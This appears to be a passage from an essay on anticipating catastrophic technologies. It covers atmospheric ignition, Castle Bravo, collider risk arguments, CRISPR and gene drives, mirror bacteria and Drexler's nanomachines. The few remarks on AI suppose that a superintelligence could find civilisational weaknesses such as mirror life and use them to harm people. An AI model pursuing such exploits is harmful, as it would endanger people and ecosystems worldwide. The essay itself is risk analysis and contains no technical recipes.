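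A large ball of hot air also loses energy in a second way. Light takes longer to escape, so more of it collides with hot electrons and carries off some of their energy. The three physicists calculated that this would stop the reaction after it had spread a few hundred metres.

No bomb of the time could have heated enough air. The fastest particles from nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so they would escape from a smaller ball of hot air and carry their energy away. Heating just the nuclei in a ball of that radius to 10 MeV would take as much energy as 23,000 megatons of TNT. At most 1 per cent of an atomic bomb's energy could go into heating the air this way, so the Trinity bomb was too weak by a factor of about 100 million. The abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that only bombs that "greatly exceed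 the bombs now under consideration" could reach such temperatures.

### The doubts that remained

The three physicists left open a remote chance that the air would burn in some less simple way than the one they had analysed. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

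They gave no probability of disaster. But in 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how anyone could have calculated such a number. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

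Other physicists looked for reassurance that did not depend on the report's details. In a 1946 article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe compared the material around an exploding bomb with the centres of ordinary stars. The centres are much hotter, at about 20 million degrees, so nuclear reactions should be more frequent there than around the bomb, yet stars burn for billions of years without exploding.

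In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite a planet. They found that the Earth's air could not sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. An ocean might sustain one if it had about twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as Earth's and a 20-million-megaton bomb exploded in it. *(Don't fear) the strangelet* adds that more than two thousand nuclear explosions since Trinity have not ignited the atmosphere.

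### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, within a range of roughly 4 to 8, and got about 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing, but it reacted and supplied much of the energy.

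The explosion threw up powdered coral, which came down as radioactive fallout on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. The Americans took three days to evacuate the islanders, and many developed radiation sickness. Within a week American officials had organised a secret medical study of them. In 2021 nobody lived on Rongelap. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator, Kuboyama Aikichi, died six months later.

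The designers at Los Alamos could have avoided this mistake without imagining a new substance or a new law of nature. They knew that the bomb contained lithium-7 and could have asked what would happen if it reacted, but they had made a closed list assumption that was false.

The ignition calculation also relied on a list of reactions, but its margins left much more room for mistakes. If nitrogen had released energy two and a half times as fast as the report assumed, an error as large as the one at Bikini, the safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.6. Air at 100 billion degrees would then have gone on burning until the other losses put it out. But no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. Even if all of Castle Bravo's energy had gone into heating the air, it would have been about 1,500 times too little.

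The two groups also had different aims. Konopinski and his colleagues wanted an upper limit on the danger, so when they didn't know a reaction rate they chose a high one. The bomb designers wanted a best estimate, which can be wrong in either direction, so anyone who uses one to decide how far away people should live needs to add a margin.

Ord points out that scientists use the word "conservative" in two conflicting ways. In ordinary research it means assuming that nothing dramatic will happen, but when lives are at stake it means assuming that things may be worse than they look. Treating lithium-7 as inert was conservative only in the first sense.

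Ord doubts that the wartime group handled the ignition question well enough. Secrecy prevented outside scientists from checking the work, and people who wanted the bomb had a reason to hope it was safe. He would have liked a second team to work on the problem independently and a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead. He also says we should demand less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in such a calculation, and takes Castle Bravo as evidence that the real chance may have been higher. Castle Bravo is a fair warning about overconfidence, but a wrong best estimate is weak evidence that a generous upper limit will fail, and we can't infer from one famous mistake how often such mistakes happen.

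### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to take such mistakes into account. Suppose an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens and *A* that the argument is sound. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*)*P*(not *A*).

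Suppose the argument looks very solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that a catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and put that chance at one in a thousand too. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million:

*P*(*X*) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Even if the experts refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. They would do more good by finding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion.

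An argument can go wrong in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was at fault because it did not include heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet. At Castle Bravo the theory was adequate but the model left out a reaction. The calculations were at fault in 1999, when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

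Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on it. These figures make a one in a thousand chance of a flawed argument look reasonable, or even optimistic, for a complicated risk assessment. They are only a rough guide, because many errors do not change the conclusion. A bridge safety report could misstate the weight of the handrail and still be right that the bridge is safe.

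One objection is that a flaw could equally make the danger smaller. Ord and colleagues reply that a risk of one in a billion can't fall much but can rise a great deal. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid us from ever dropping a pencil, since no argument that it is safe is perfect. They answer that not dropping it might be just as dangerous, which is the test of alternative effects that Hansson applied to mere possibility arguments. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and we should accept the report's figure, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the original.

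The hardest number to estimate is *P*(*X* | not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. The catch-all in Bayes' theorem poses the same difficulty, because "the argument is wrong somehow" makes no definite prediction. If we put this chance at one in ten rather than one in a thousand, the total rises to about one in ten thousand. The formula doesn't determine which value is right, but it shows which number we need to argue about. A defender who has "proved" that an AI cannot build some weapon needs to estimate how likely the proof is to contain a mistake, and how likely the AI would be to build the weapon if it did.

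### Evidence from cosmic rays

Physicists faced similar questions when they built particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the nuclei it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Others feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might make a black hole.

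The best-known reply is that such collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, many with more energy than any collider can supply, and the Moon has survived. The argument works without a complete list of the ways a collision might destroy a planet, because a process nobody has thought of would also have destroyed the Moon if natural collisions could set it off.

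Frisch's argument from natural uranium deposits failed because it did not cover purified uranium. Colliders differ from nature more subtly, because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon sends its debris onward at great speed, while debris from two beams that collide head-on may move slowly and have more time to react with the matter around it.

The physicist Arnon Dar and his colleagues dealt with this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced slow strangelets, the strangelets would eventually end up in new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. Dar's team calculated that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year. But Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 0.3 per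 cent, far above the risk Dar's team calculated.

In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the collider arguments. Even if such disasters were common, any observers would be on planets that had escaped them, so our own planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The same problem weakens the evidence from two thousand bomb tests, since nobody would have survived to record a failure. Evidence from distant stars doesn't have this problem, because we would still be here if they had exploded.

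Kent objects to how physicists interpreted these limits. Over RHIC's planned ten years, Dar's limit came to two in a hundred million. With six billion people on Earth, that allows up to 120 expected deaths, which Kent thinks few people would accept without further argument. But he stresses that the figure is only an upper limit on the risk. The actual risk may be far lower or zero, and physicists have theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist.

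For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined several arguments about black holes. According to several theories, any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that got stuck in the Earth without destroying it. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would consume the Earth either too slowly to matter within the planet's lifetime or so quickly that similar black holes would already have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, and the last relies on observation. They still wanted more independent checks before the collider started.

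*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. That figure can describe the risk only if the argument behind it is sound. For the total risk to be that low, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would also have to be below 10<sup>−40</sup>, and nobody's record of calculating correctly justifies that much confidence.

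## CRISPR and mirror bacteria

Biologists could already edit genes in the 1990s, but the work was slow and expensive. In 2012 a cheap and easy method, CRISPR, came out of research on how bacteria fight viruses, where almost nobody had been looking for one. By contrast, scientists have already explained why mirror bacteria might kill people, animals and plants all over the world, even though nobody can make them.

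### From odd repeats to a cutting tool

Doctors hoped to correct faulty genes long before they knew how. Theodore Friedmann and Richard Roblin discussed the prospects and dangers of gene therapy in *Science* in 1972. By the mid-1990s biologists knew they needed a tool that could cut DNA at a chosen place. They could then edit the DNA there, because a cell repairing a cut will sometimes copy in new DNA that someone has supplied.

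The best tool came from an unexpected source. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues in Osaka were reading the DNA of a common gut bacterium when they found a short sequence repeated five times, with different sequences in between. They reported that they didn't know what it was for. A few years later Francisco Mojica, a doctoral student in Alicante, found similar repeats in a microbe from salt ponds. The two species are very distantly related, which suggested to him that the repeats did something important. Biologists later named them CRISPR.

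In 2003 Mojica compared the sequences between the repeats with published DNA and found that some matched viruses that attack microbes. He concluded that the repeats belonged to an immune system that keeps a record of past infections. Several journals rejected his paper before one published it in 2005. Two groups in France published similar findings that year.

The first experimental proof that CRISPR defends bacteria against viruses came from Danisco, a food company that sold bacteria for making yogurt and wanted to protect them from viruses. In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and their colleagues exposed the bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces of viral DNA between their CRISPR repeats. When the team removed those pieces, the bacteria lost their resistance. A year later Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that a CRISPR system attacks DNA,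 and noted that this might be useful outside bacteria.

In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues turned the system into a tool. A protein called Cas9 carries a short guide made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and cuts DNA at places that match the guide. To cut somewhere else, a biologist only has to change the guide. Virginijus Siksnys's group in Vilnius independently reached a similar result. In January 2013, groups led by Feng Zhang and George Church reported that the tool worked in human cells.

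The guide matches about 20 letters of DNA. With four possible letters at each position, there are 4<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. The two strands of the human genome have only about 6 billion positions where a 20-letter sequence could start, so if the letters were random, a given sequence would have about a 1 in 180 chance of appearing in the genome. Near matches are much more common, and Cas9 sometimes cuts at those too.

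### What was new about CRISPR

Biologists had been cutting DNA at chosen places since 1996, when Srinivasan Chandrasegaran's group attached a cutting enzyme to zinc fingers, small pieces of protein that each recognise about three letters of DNA. Each new target required a new protein, and designing one could take months and still fail because neighbouring fingers interfere with one another. TALENs, which arrived around 2010, use one piece of protein for each letter and are much easier to design, but each target still needs a long new protein.

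With CRISPR the protein stays the same, and a biologist can order a new guide that arrives within days. Heidi Ledford reported in *Nature* in 2015 that a zinc-finger tool cost $5,000 or more to order, whereas a CRISPR experiment could cost as little as $30. Within a few years Addgene, a non-profit that distributes genetic material to laboratories, had sent out tens of thousands of CRISPR samples.

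Before CRISPR, the obstacle to cheap gene editing was the difficulty of designing proteins. This was a limit of technique, and nobody had claimed that physics ruled out cheap gene editing. CRISPR got around the difficulty much as Marconi's signals got around the horizon. A threat model written in 2005 could have included gene editing and still badly underestimated how many people would soon be able to do it.

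The risk of a serious accident depends heavily on how many laboratories have a certain ability. Suppose each laboratory with that ability has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing such an accident. With 100 laboratories, the chance of at least one accident in a year is about 0.1 per cent. With 10,000, it is nearly 10 per cent, even though the risk at each laboratory is the same.

### Gene drives

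CRISPR also made an older idea, the gene drive, practical. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring. In 2003 the biologist Austin Burt proposed a way to pass an altered gene to nearly all of them. The altered gene would carry instructions for an enzyme that cuts the ordinary copy on the partner chromosome, and the cell would then repair the cut by copying the altered gene across.

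Let *p* be the share of gene copies in a population that are still ordinary. If animals mate at random, the copying never fails and the altered gene does no harm, an animal can pass on an ordinary copy only if it inherited two of them. The share in the next generation is therefore

*p*′ = *p*².

If 1 per cent of copies carry the drive at first, *p* is 0.99. After nine generations it is 0.99<sup>512</sup>, or about 0.006, so more than 99 per cent of copies carry the drive. An ordinary gene that made no difference to survival would still be at about 1 per cent.

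Nine generations may take half a year in mosquitoes but take more than two centuries in people, so a gene drive would be a very slow weapon against people directly. Someone might still use one against insects or other species that people depend on.

Some natural enzymes copy themselves in this way, but each cuts at its own particular sequence, and Burt knew they were very hard to redirect. Cas9 solved that problem. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, dates the CRISPR version to 2013 and credits Kevin Esvelt, a biologist now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt, Church and their colleagues published the idea in July 2014, before they had built such a drive. They described possible safeguards, including a second drive that could overwrite the first, and in a companion article they called for public discussion and better regulation.

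Eight months later Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier reported that they had made a CRISPR gene drive work in fruit flies. The warning gave regulators very little time, but it did get other biologists to discuss how to contain such experiments. In 2018 researchers released a drive into caged populations of malaria mosquitoes. It reached every mosquito within seven to eleven generations and the populations collapsed, according to Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?*

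Doudna also raised concerns early. In 2015 she and other scientists urged colleagues not to make heritable changes to human embryos. In 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. In the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility of Bioscientists*, Doudna argues for a framework that scientists would respect and "a culture of responsible use of CRISPR". She also mentions that changing an insect population could have unintended effects on the environment.

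In February 2016 James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, listed genome editing in the weapons of mass destruction section of his annual threat assessment, citing its low cost, wide distribution and rapid development. He described no particular weapon, so defenders could learn from the entry that more people could now do something dangerous, but not what to prepare for. The assessment came less than four years after the 2012 discovery and 13 years after Burt's proposal.

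Biologists took 25 years to get from the first CRISPR repeats to a programmable tool, though few people worked on the repeats for most of that time. They used the tool in human cells within a year and made the first gene drive in an animal within three, and regulators approved the first treatment after 11. Mojica searched published sequences and found that some of the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, so someone who had read all those sequences might have noticed the match as soon as enough viral DNA was available. Showing how the system cut DNA required experiments, and the treatment required trials in patients.

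### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. The two forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they fit differently into other handed molecules, just as a right hand doesn't fit properly into a left glove. For example, one form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because receptors in the nose are handed too.

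All known life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness throughout. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) explains that existing life could not evolve into one, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once. People might one day make one in a laboratory.

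Ordinary bacteria often get into the body through small injuries or the lining of the gut, and the immune system usually detects and kills them. Timothy Hand, an immunologist in Pittsburgh, told Ornes that he wasn't worried when he first heard about mirror bacteria, because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He became worried when he considered the steps that come before antibodies. The cells that detect and seize invaders use handed proteins for both jobs, so they might miss a mirror bacterium altogether. Adamala and colleagues also report that, in experiments, mirror proteins resist the cutting that prepares them for immune cells to recognise, and don't reliably lead to antibodies.

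Similar problems might affect animals and plants, so one mirror bacterium might infect an unusually wide range of species. Outside the body, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to eat it. Adamala and colleagues say they can't rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, but they don't say how likely this is.

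Medicine would offer some protection. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), a few existing antibiotics would still work because they do not depend on handedness, and scientists should be able to develop new drugs and vaccines. But treating every threatened species would probably be impossible.

### How the warning came about

Chemists made the first mirror protein in 1992. In response, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life if it escaped from a laboratory. Hardly anyone followed this up, because the prospect seemed remote.

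In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. One of their favourites was a mirror bacterium, which might make new drugs or help biologists understand the origin of life. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was cool, and that the meeting included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease. The foundation later awarded some of the researchers three million dollars to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

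Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been collecting research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and someone there suggested mirror life as a possible risk. In 2019 it began to fund Esvelt's work on biosecurity, including whether mirror life was dangerous. Esvelt grew worried, and in February 2022 he explained his concerns over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, so he asked leading ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't find one either.

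In late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of scientists asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's survival, but nobody managed to. The experts' failure is some evidence for the hypothesis, but they had no mirror cell to test it on.

The article by Adamala and colleagues appeared in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors worked in nine countries, including China, India, Brazil and the United States. They included Church, Esvelt, Glass and Relman, the genome pioneer Craig Venter, and the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Kate Adamala had shared in the 2019 grant. Most of the authors say they were sceptical at first. Several were giving up their own projects, which is a reason to doubt that they exaggerated the danger for their own gain.

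*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts estimate one to three decades, although George Church has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work.

The case against making mirror bacteria does well on Hansson's two tests for mere possibility arguments, alternative effects and alternative causes. On the first, the main benefit would be a supply of mirror molecules for medicine, and chemists can make those in other ways. We would lose little by not making the bacteria, just as the visitor to the arms factory loses little by putting the pistol down. On the second, evolution can't produce mirror life, so the danger comes specifically from trying to make it. Even someone who thinks the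 warning is 90 per cent likely to be mistaken has little reason to go ahead.

### Objections to the warning

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror molecules and opposes a broad halt to the research. Zhu (2025) notes that dozens of groups have studied such molecules over the past three decades to understand biology and develop treatments. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post about his article, quotes him as saying that a mirror organism is "well beyond the reach of present-day science". He compares a ban now to outlawing alternating current before electrification. His case is a good argument for letting chemists continue to make mirror drugs, which Adamala and colleagues also want. It is a weaker argument against banning the organisms themselves, since they could still be dangerous even if they won't be possible for a long time.

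The same post describes an essay by Alexander Titus, who argues that people have repeatedly demanded bans on new biology for fear of disasters that never came. But some of those worries led to precautions. In 1975 geneticists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for moving genes between species, and it is hard to know how much those rules contributed to the good record since then.

Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist in Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues accept this disadvantage, but reply that many nutrients have no handedness and that freedom from predators might make up for the rest. Ornes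 also mentions scientists who point out that certain carbohydrates exist in both forms, including in germs, and that the immune system can recognise both. This shows that opposite handedness doesn't always hide a molecule from the immune system, but not whether the immune system would respond well enough to a cell in which everything is reversed.

Researchers can study some of these questions safely by testing how the immune system responds to mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. They can't measure how a mirror bacterium would spread in the wild without making one, and by then it might be too late to act on what they learn.

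### Policy in late 2026

Most participants in the debate agree that mirror molecules pose little risk and that self-replicating mirror life poses a great deal. The Scientific Advisory Board of the UN Secretary-General, quoted by the United Nations University, considers the risks low for the former and "extraordinarily high" for the latter. Participants disagree about where research should stop between the two. WHO reports that some scientists would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the parts of a cell that make proteins. Zhu wants to develop them because they could speed up drug discovery.

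Two of the 38 authors, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, favour a flexible approach. In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Issues in Science and Technology), they and three co-authors propose that researchers stop at agreed points and consider whether to continue. A scientist at the research organisation RAND replies in the same magazine, in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, that decision points are not enough, because people who want to do harm could continue from where legitimate research stopped. He would keep everyone much further from creating mirror life, even if that meant missing some useful discoveries.

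UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells, and large funders such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation have said they won't fund research leading to a mirror microbe. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying to make one. But these measures depend heavily on voluntary restraint. A RAND summary from August 2026, reposted in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), finds no concerted effort to govern the field. In November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) was still introducing officials to the basic facts. That month, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life.

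Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that governments have to act before the first mirror organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards and there are few reliable early warning signs. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects others are trying. They worry that someone might reject the warning or believe mirror life could be a controllable weapon.

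Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees a better chance of agreement on mirror bacteria than on nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons already existed when experts raised the alarm and because they gave their owners a strategic advantage. The point about timing is too simple, since Szilard tried to keep research on chain reactions secret years before anyone had a bomb. The strategic advantage is a more persuasive difference, because it is easier to give up something that hardly anyone wants.

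### Why one warning came before the discovery

People could tell that mirror bacteria were possible without any new discovery. Chemical reactions work the same way in mirror image, for all practical purposes, so a mirror copy of a living bacterium should also live if it has suitable food. What ordinary bacteria can do is therefore a lower bound on what is possible. Immunologists also knew that the body's defences depend on the handedness of molecules. People could work out much of the danger by combining these facts, even though the organism itself remained in the third grade of knowledge, something they could imagine but not make.

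In 2000, someone could have warned that gene editing might suddenly become cheap, but they lacked the crucial fact about CRISPR and had no reason to look for the cause in the repeated DNA sequences of a salt-pond microbe. Gene drives were an intermediate case. Burt had described what a drive would do and named the missing part, an enzyme that people could direct to a chosen DNA sequence. Anyone who took his proposal seriously could have watched for such an enzyme and recognised the danger in 2012.

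Even the warning about mirror bacteria took 32 years to get from a brief remark to a thorough analysis. Glass told Ornes that chemists didn't know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. An AI that had read the literature of all these fields might have put the facts together much sooner, and could have used them to warn people or to harm them.

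*Robust to what?* argues more broadly that civilisation depends on many "hidden invariants", conditions that have always held and that nobody thinks to protect, such as the shared handedness of life. A superintelligence could search for more. Mirror bacteria are good evidence that at least one such weakness exists, but we can infer little from one example about how many others there are or how easy they would be to exploit. *Robust to what?* also suggests that a superintelligence could radically shorten the decade or more that mirror life is likely to take. But the idea has been available since 1992, and a great deal of laboratory work remains, which faster thinking would shorten only in part.

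## Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described machines, with parts the size of molecules, that could build a huge range of things, including copies of themselves. He warned that such machines might escape and turn the living world into more machines. People came to call this disaster "grey goo".

Biologists can be fairly sure that a mirror bacterium would work, because ordinary bacteria do. Nothing that already works is as similar to Drexler's machines, so he and his colleagues had to rely on calculation. They tried to work out both the least and the most that such machines could do. Their work is the most developed attempt to study a technology that no one can build yet but that an AI might use.

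### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. According to LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering*, an exploratory engineer designs a product to find out what a future factory could make, rather than to make the product, as an ordinary engineer would.

Drexler's example, in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is spaceflight. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large rocket, but physicists understood rocket propulsion, and engineers could estimate how strong and heavy large aluminium structures would be. They concluded that a rocket with several stages could reach orbit. A rocket has to gain about 9.4 km per second to get there, and its exhaust leaves at about 3 km per second. Its weight with fuel, divided by its weight without, must therefore be at least

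*e*<sup>9.4/3</sup> ≈ 23.

That leaves only about 4 per cent of the starting weight for tanks, engines and cargo. If two stages each provide half the change in speed, each needs a ratio of about 4.8, which leaves 21 per cent of the weight at the start of its burn.

This kind of reasoning works only where the science is mature. According to *Theoretical Applied Science*, we can't use it to learn about wormholes, because the physics behind them is too new, or about dramatic improvements in weather forecasting, because those would depend on new discoveries.

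Exploratory engineers choose designs that are easy to analyse, even if others would work better. When they are unsure of a number, they assume an unfavourable value. If the design still works, it sets a floor on what is possible. In *Nanosystems* (1992), for example, Drexler designed a computer out of sliding rods because they were easier to analyse than electronics. Later designs suggest that he was cautious. He had sketched a robot arm with millions of atoms, and a later design for a similar machine needed only 2,596, though it too exists only on paper.

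Drexler imagines a "nanofactory", perhaps the size of a desk, in which conveyor belts bring molecules together to react. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) records his estimate of its speed. A belt that moves at 10 cm per second and carries parts one nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart can supply 100 million reactions per second. Drexler divides this by 100 to be conservative. He concludes that a factory about a metre across could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

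He also says that grey goo has nothing to do with such factories. Like a car factory, a nanofactory couldn't sustain itself in a forest. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) likewise argue that manufacturers don't need machines that can copy themselves in the wild. They helped write safety guidelines that rule out such machines and suggest making any self-copying device depend on artificial "vitamins" that don't exist in nature. These precautions would make an accident much less likely, but they wouldn't stop anyone trying to cause a disaster.

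### The argument from living cells

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from biology. Algae run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes follow genetic instructions to build proteins. In other organisms, proteins make harder materials, such as bone and wood. So solar-powered factories that are about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and copy themselves already exist.

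Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers could do much better than evolution, which works through small changes and rarely produces anything useless until complete. In giraffes, a nerve that links the brain to the throat runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up. The route was direct in their fish ancestors, and evolution never replaced it. Proteins also owe their folded shapes mostly to forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond, whereas an engineer could use stronger materials from the start.

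Cells prove that self-copying machines are possible. But people already live among algae and bacteria, so a nanomachine would have to be much better than a cell at something to pose a new kind of danger. Human machines often outperform living things in one respect without matching them in others. An aeroplane, for example, can carry far more than any bird but can't reproduce.

Some chemists doubt that one machine could combine the strengths of living cells and hard, dry machinery. A cell can break down its own parts and reuse them, but nobody knows how to remove atoms from diamond one by one at ordinary temperatures. Dry machinery would also need a good vacuum, and a machine that takes in material from outside would keep letting gas in. These chemists expect that a machine that solved all these problems would closely resemble a cell. One reply is that a designer could use modified cells to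 do the copying and hard machinery to make things that cells can't.

### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, was the best-known critic of Drexler's machines. In 2001 he argued that a machine that put atoms in place would need many tiny fingers to control them, but that there wouldn't be room for all the fingers and the atoms would stick to them.

Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents along with the exchange that followed. Drexler said that his machines, like enzymes and ribosomes, would need no fingers and would bring reactive molecules together without gripping each atom. Smalley asked whether the machines would contain enzymes. If so, he said, they would need water, and he pointed out that no living thing can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler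 answered that the machines would contain no enzymes. He said that conveyors would bring the right molecules together and keep the wrong ones apart, so that few unwanted reactions could occur.

Smalley was not persuaded. He said that molecules pushed together by a robot arm would usually react in the wrong way, just as you can't make two people fall in love by pushing them together. He thought that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

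Smalley was wrong to insist on a liquid. Earlier in 2003, a team in Japan had used the tip of a microscope to pick up single silicon atoms and put them back, in a vacuum and with only mechanical force. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said in 2004 that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions, but none who would endorse the argument about water. Smalley's objection about the short list of reactions is much better. Drexler's calculations suggested that the list was long, but the only way to find out is to try the reactions.

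### What experimenters have achieved

Mechanosynthesis is the use of mechanical force to guide a chemical reaction. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists five milestones toward Drexler's goal: any mechanosynthesis at all, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, a machine that can assemble others, and an object large enough to see. Experimenters have clearly reached only the first. In 1990, IBM researchers spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. The Japanese experiment followed 13 years later, and Rintamaki found only a handful of relevant experiments after that. He still thinks the mathematics of *Nanosystems* works well enough to be interesting.

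Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had built on Drexler's theories, started a project in the early 2000s to make nanofactories out of diamond. They hoped to have commercial ones by 2030. The project's simulations included tests of a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to bond chemically with the atoms to carry them, then break the bond at the right moment. In four out of five simulations, the atoms came away with the tool. In a later, more advanced simulation, the tool worked every time.

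Nobody has settled the matter in a laboratory. The physicist Philip Moriarty, who was sceptical of Drexler's ideas but thought them worth testing, led the project's only experimental team. He gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface was so hard to image that his team couldn't have checked whether the atoms had landed. The team moved to silicon and used a microscope tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch.

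A computational physicist who looked into the project in 2023 guessed that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all. As of late 2026, nobody has built one, and the project's target date is little more than three years away.

### Freitas's limits

After Drexler tried to estimate a lower limit on what molecular machines could do in *Nanosystems*, Freitas (2000) tried to estimate an upper limit on how fast free-living machines could consume all life on Earth, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*.

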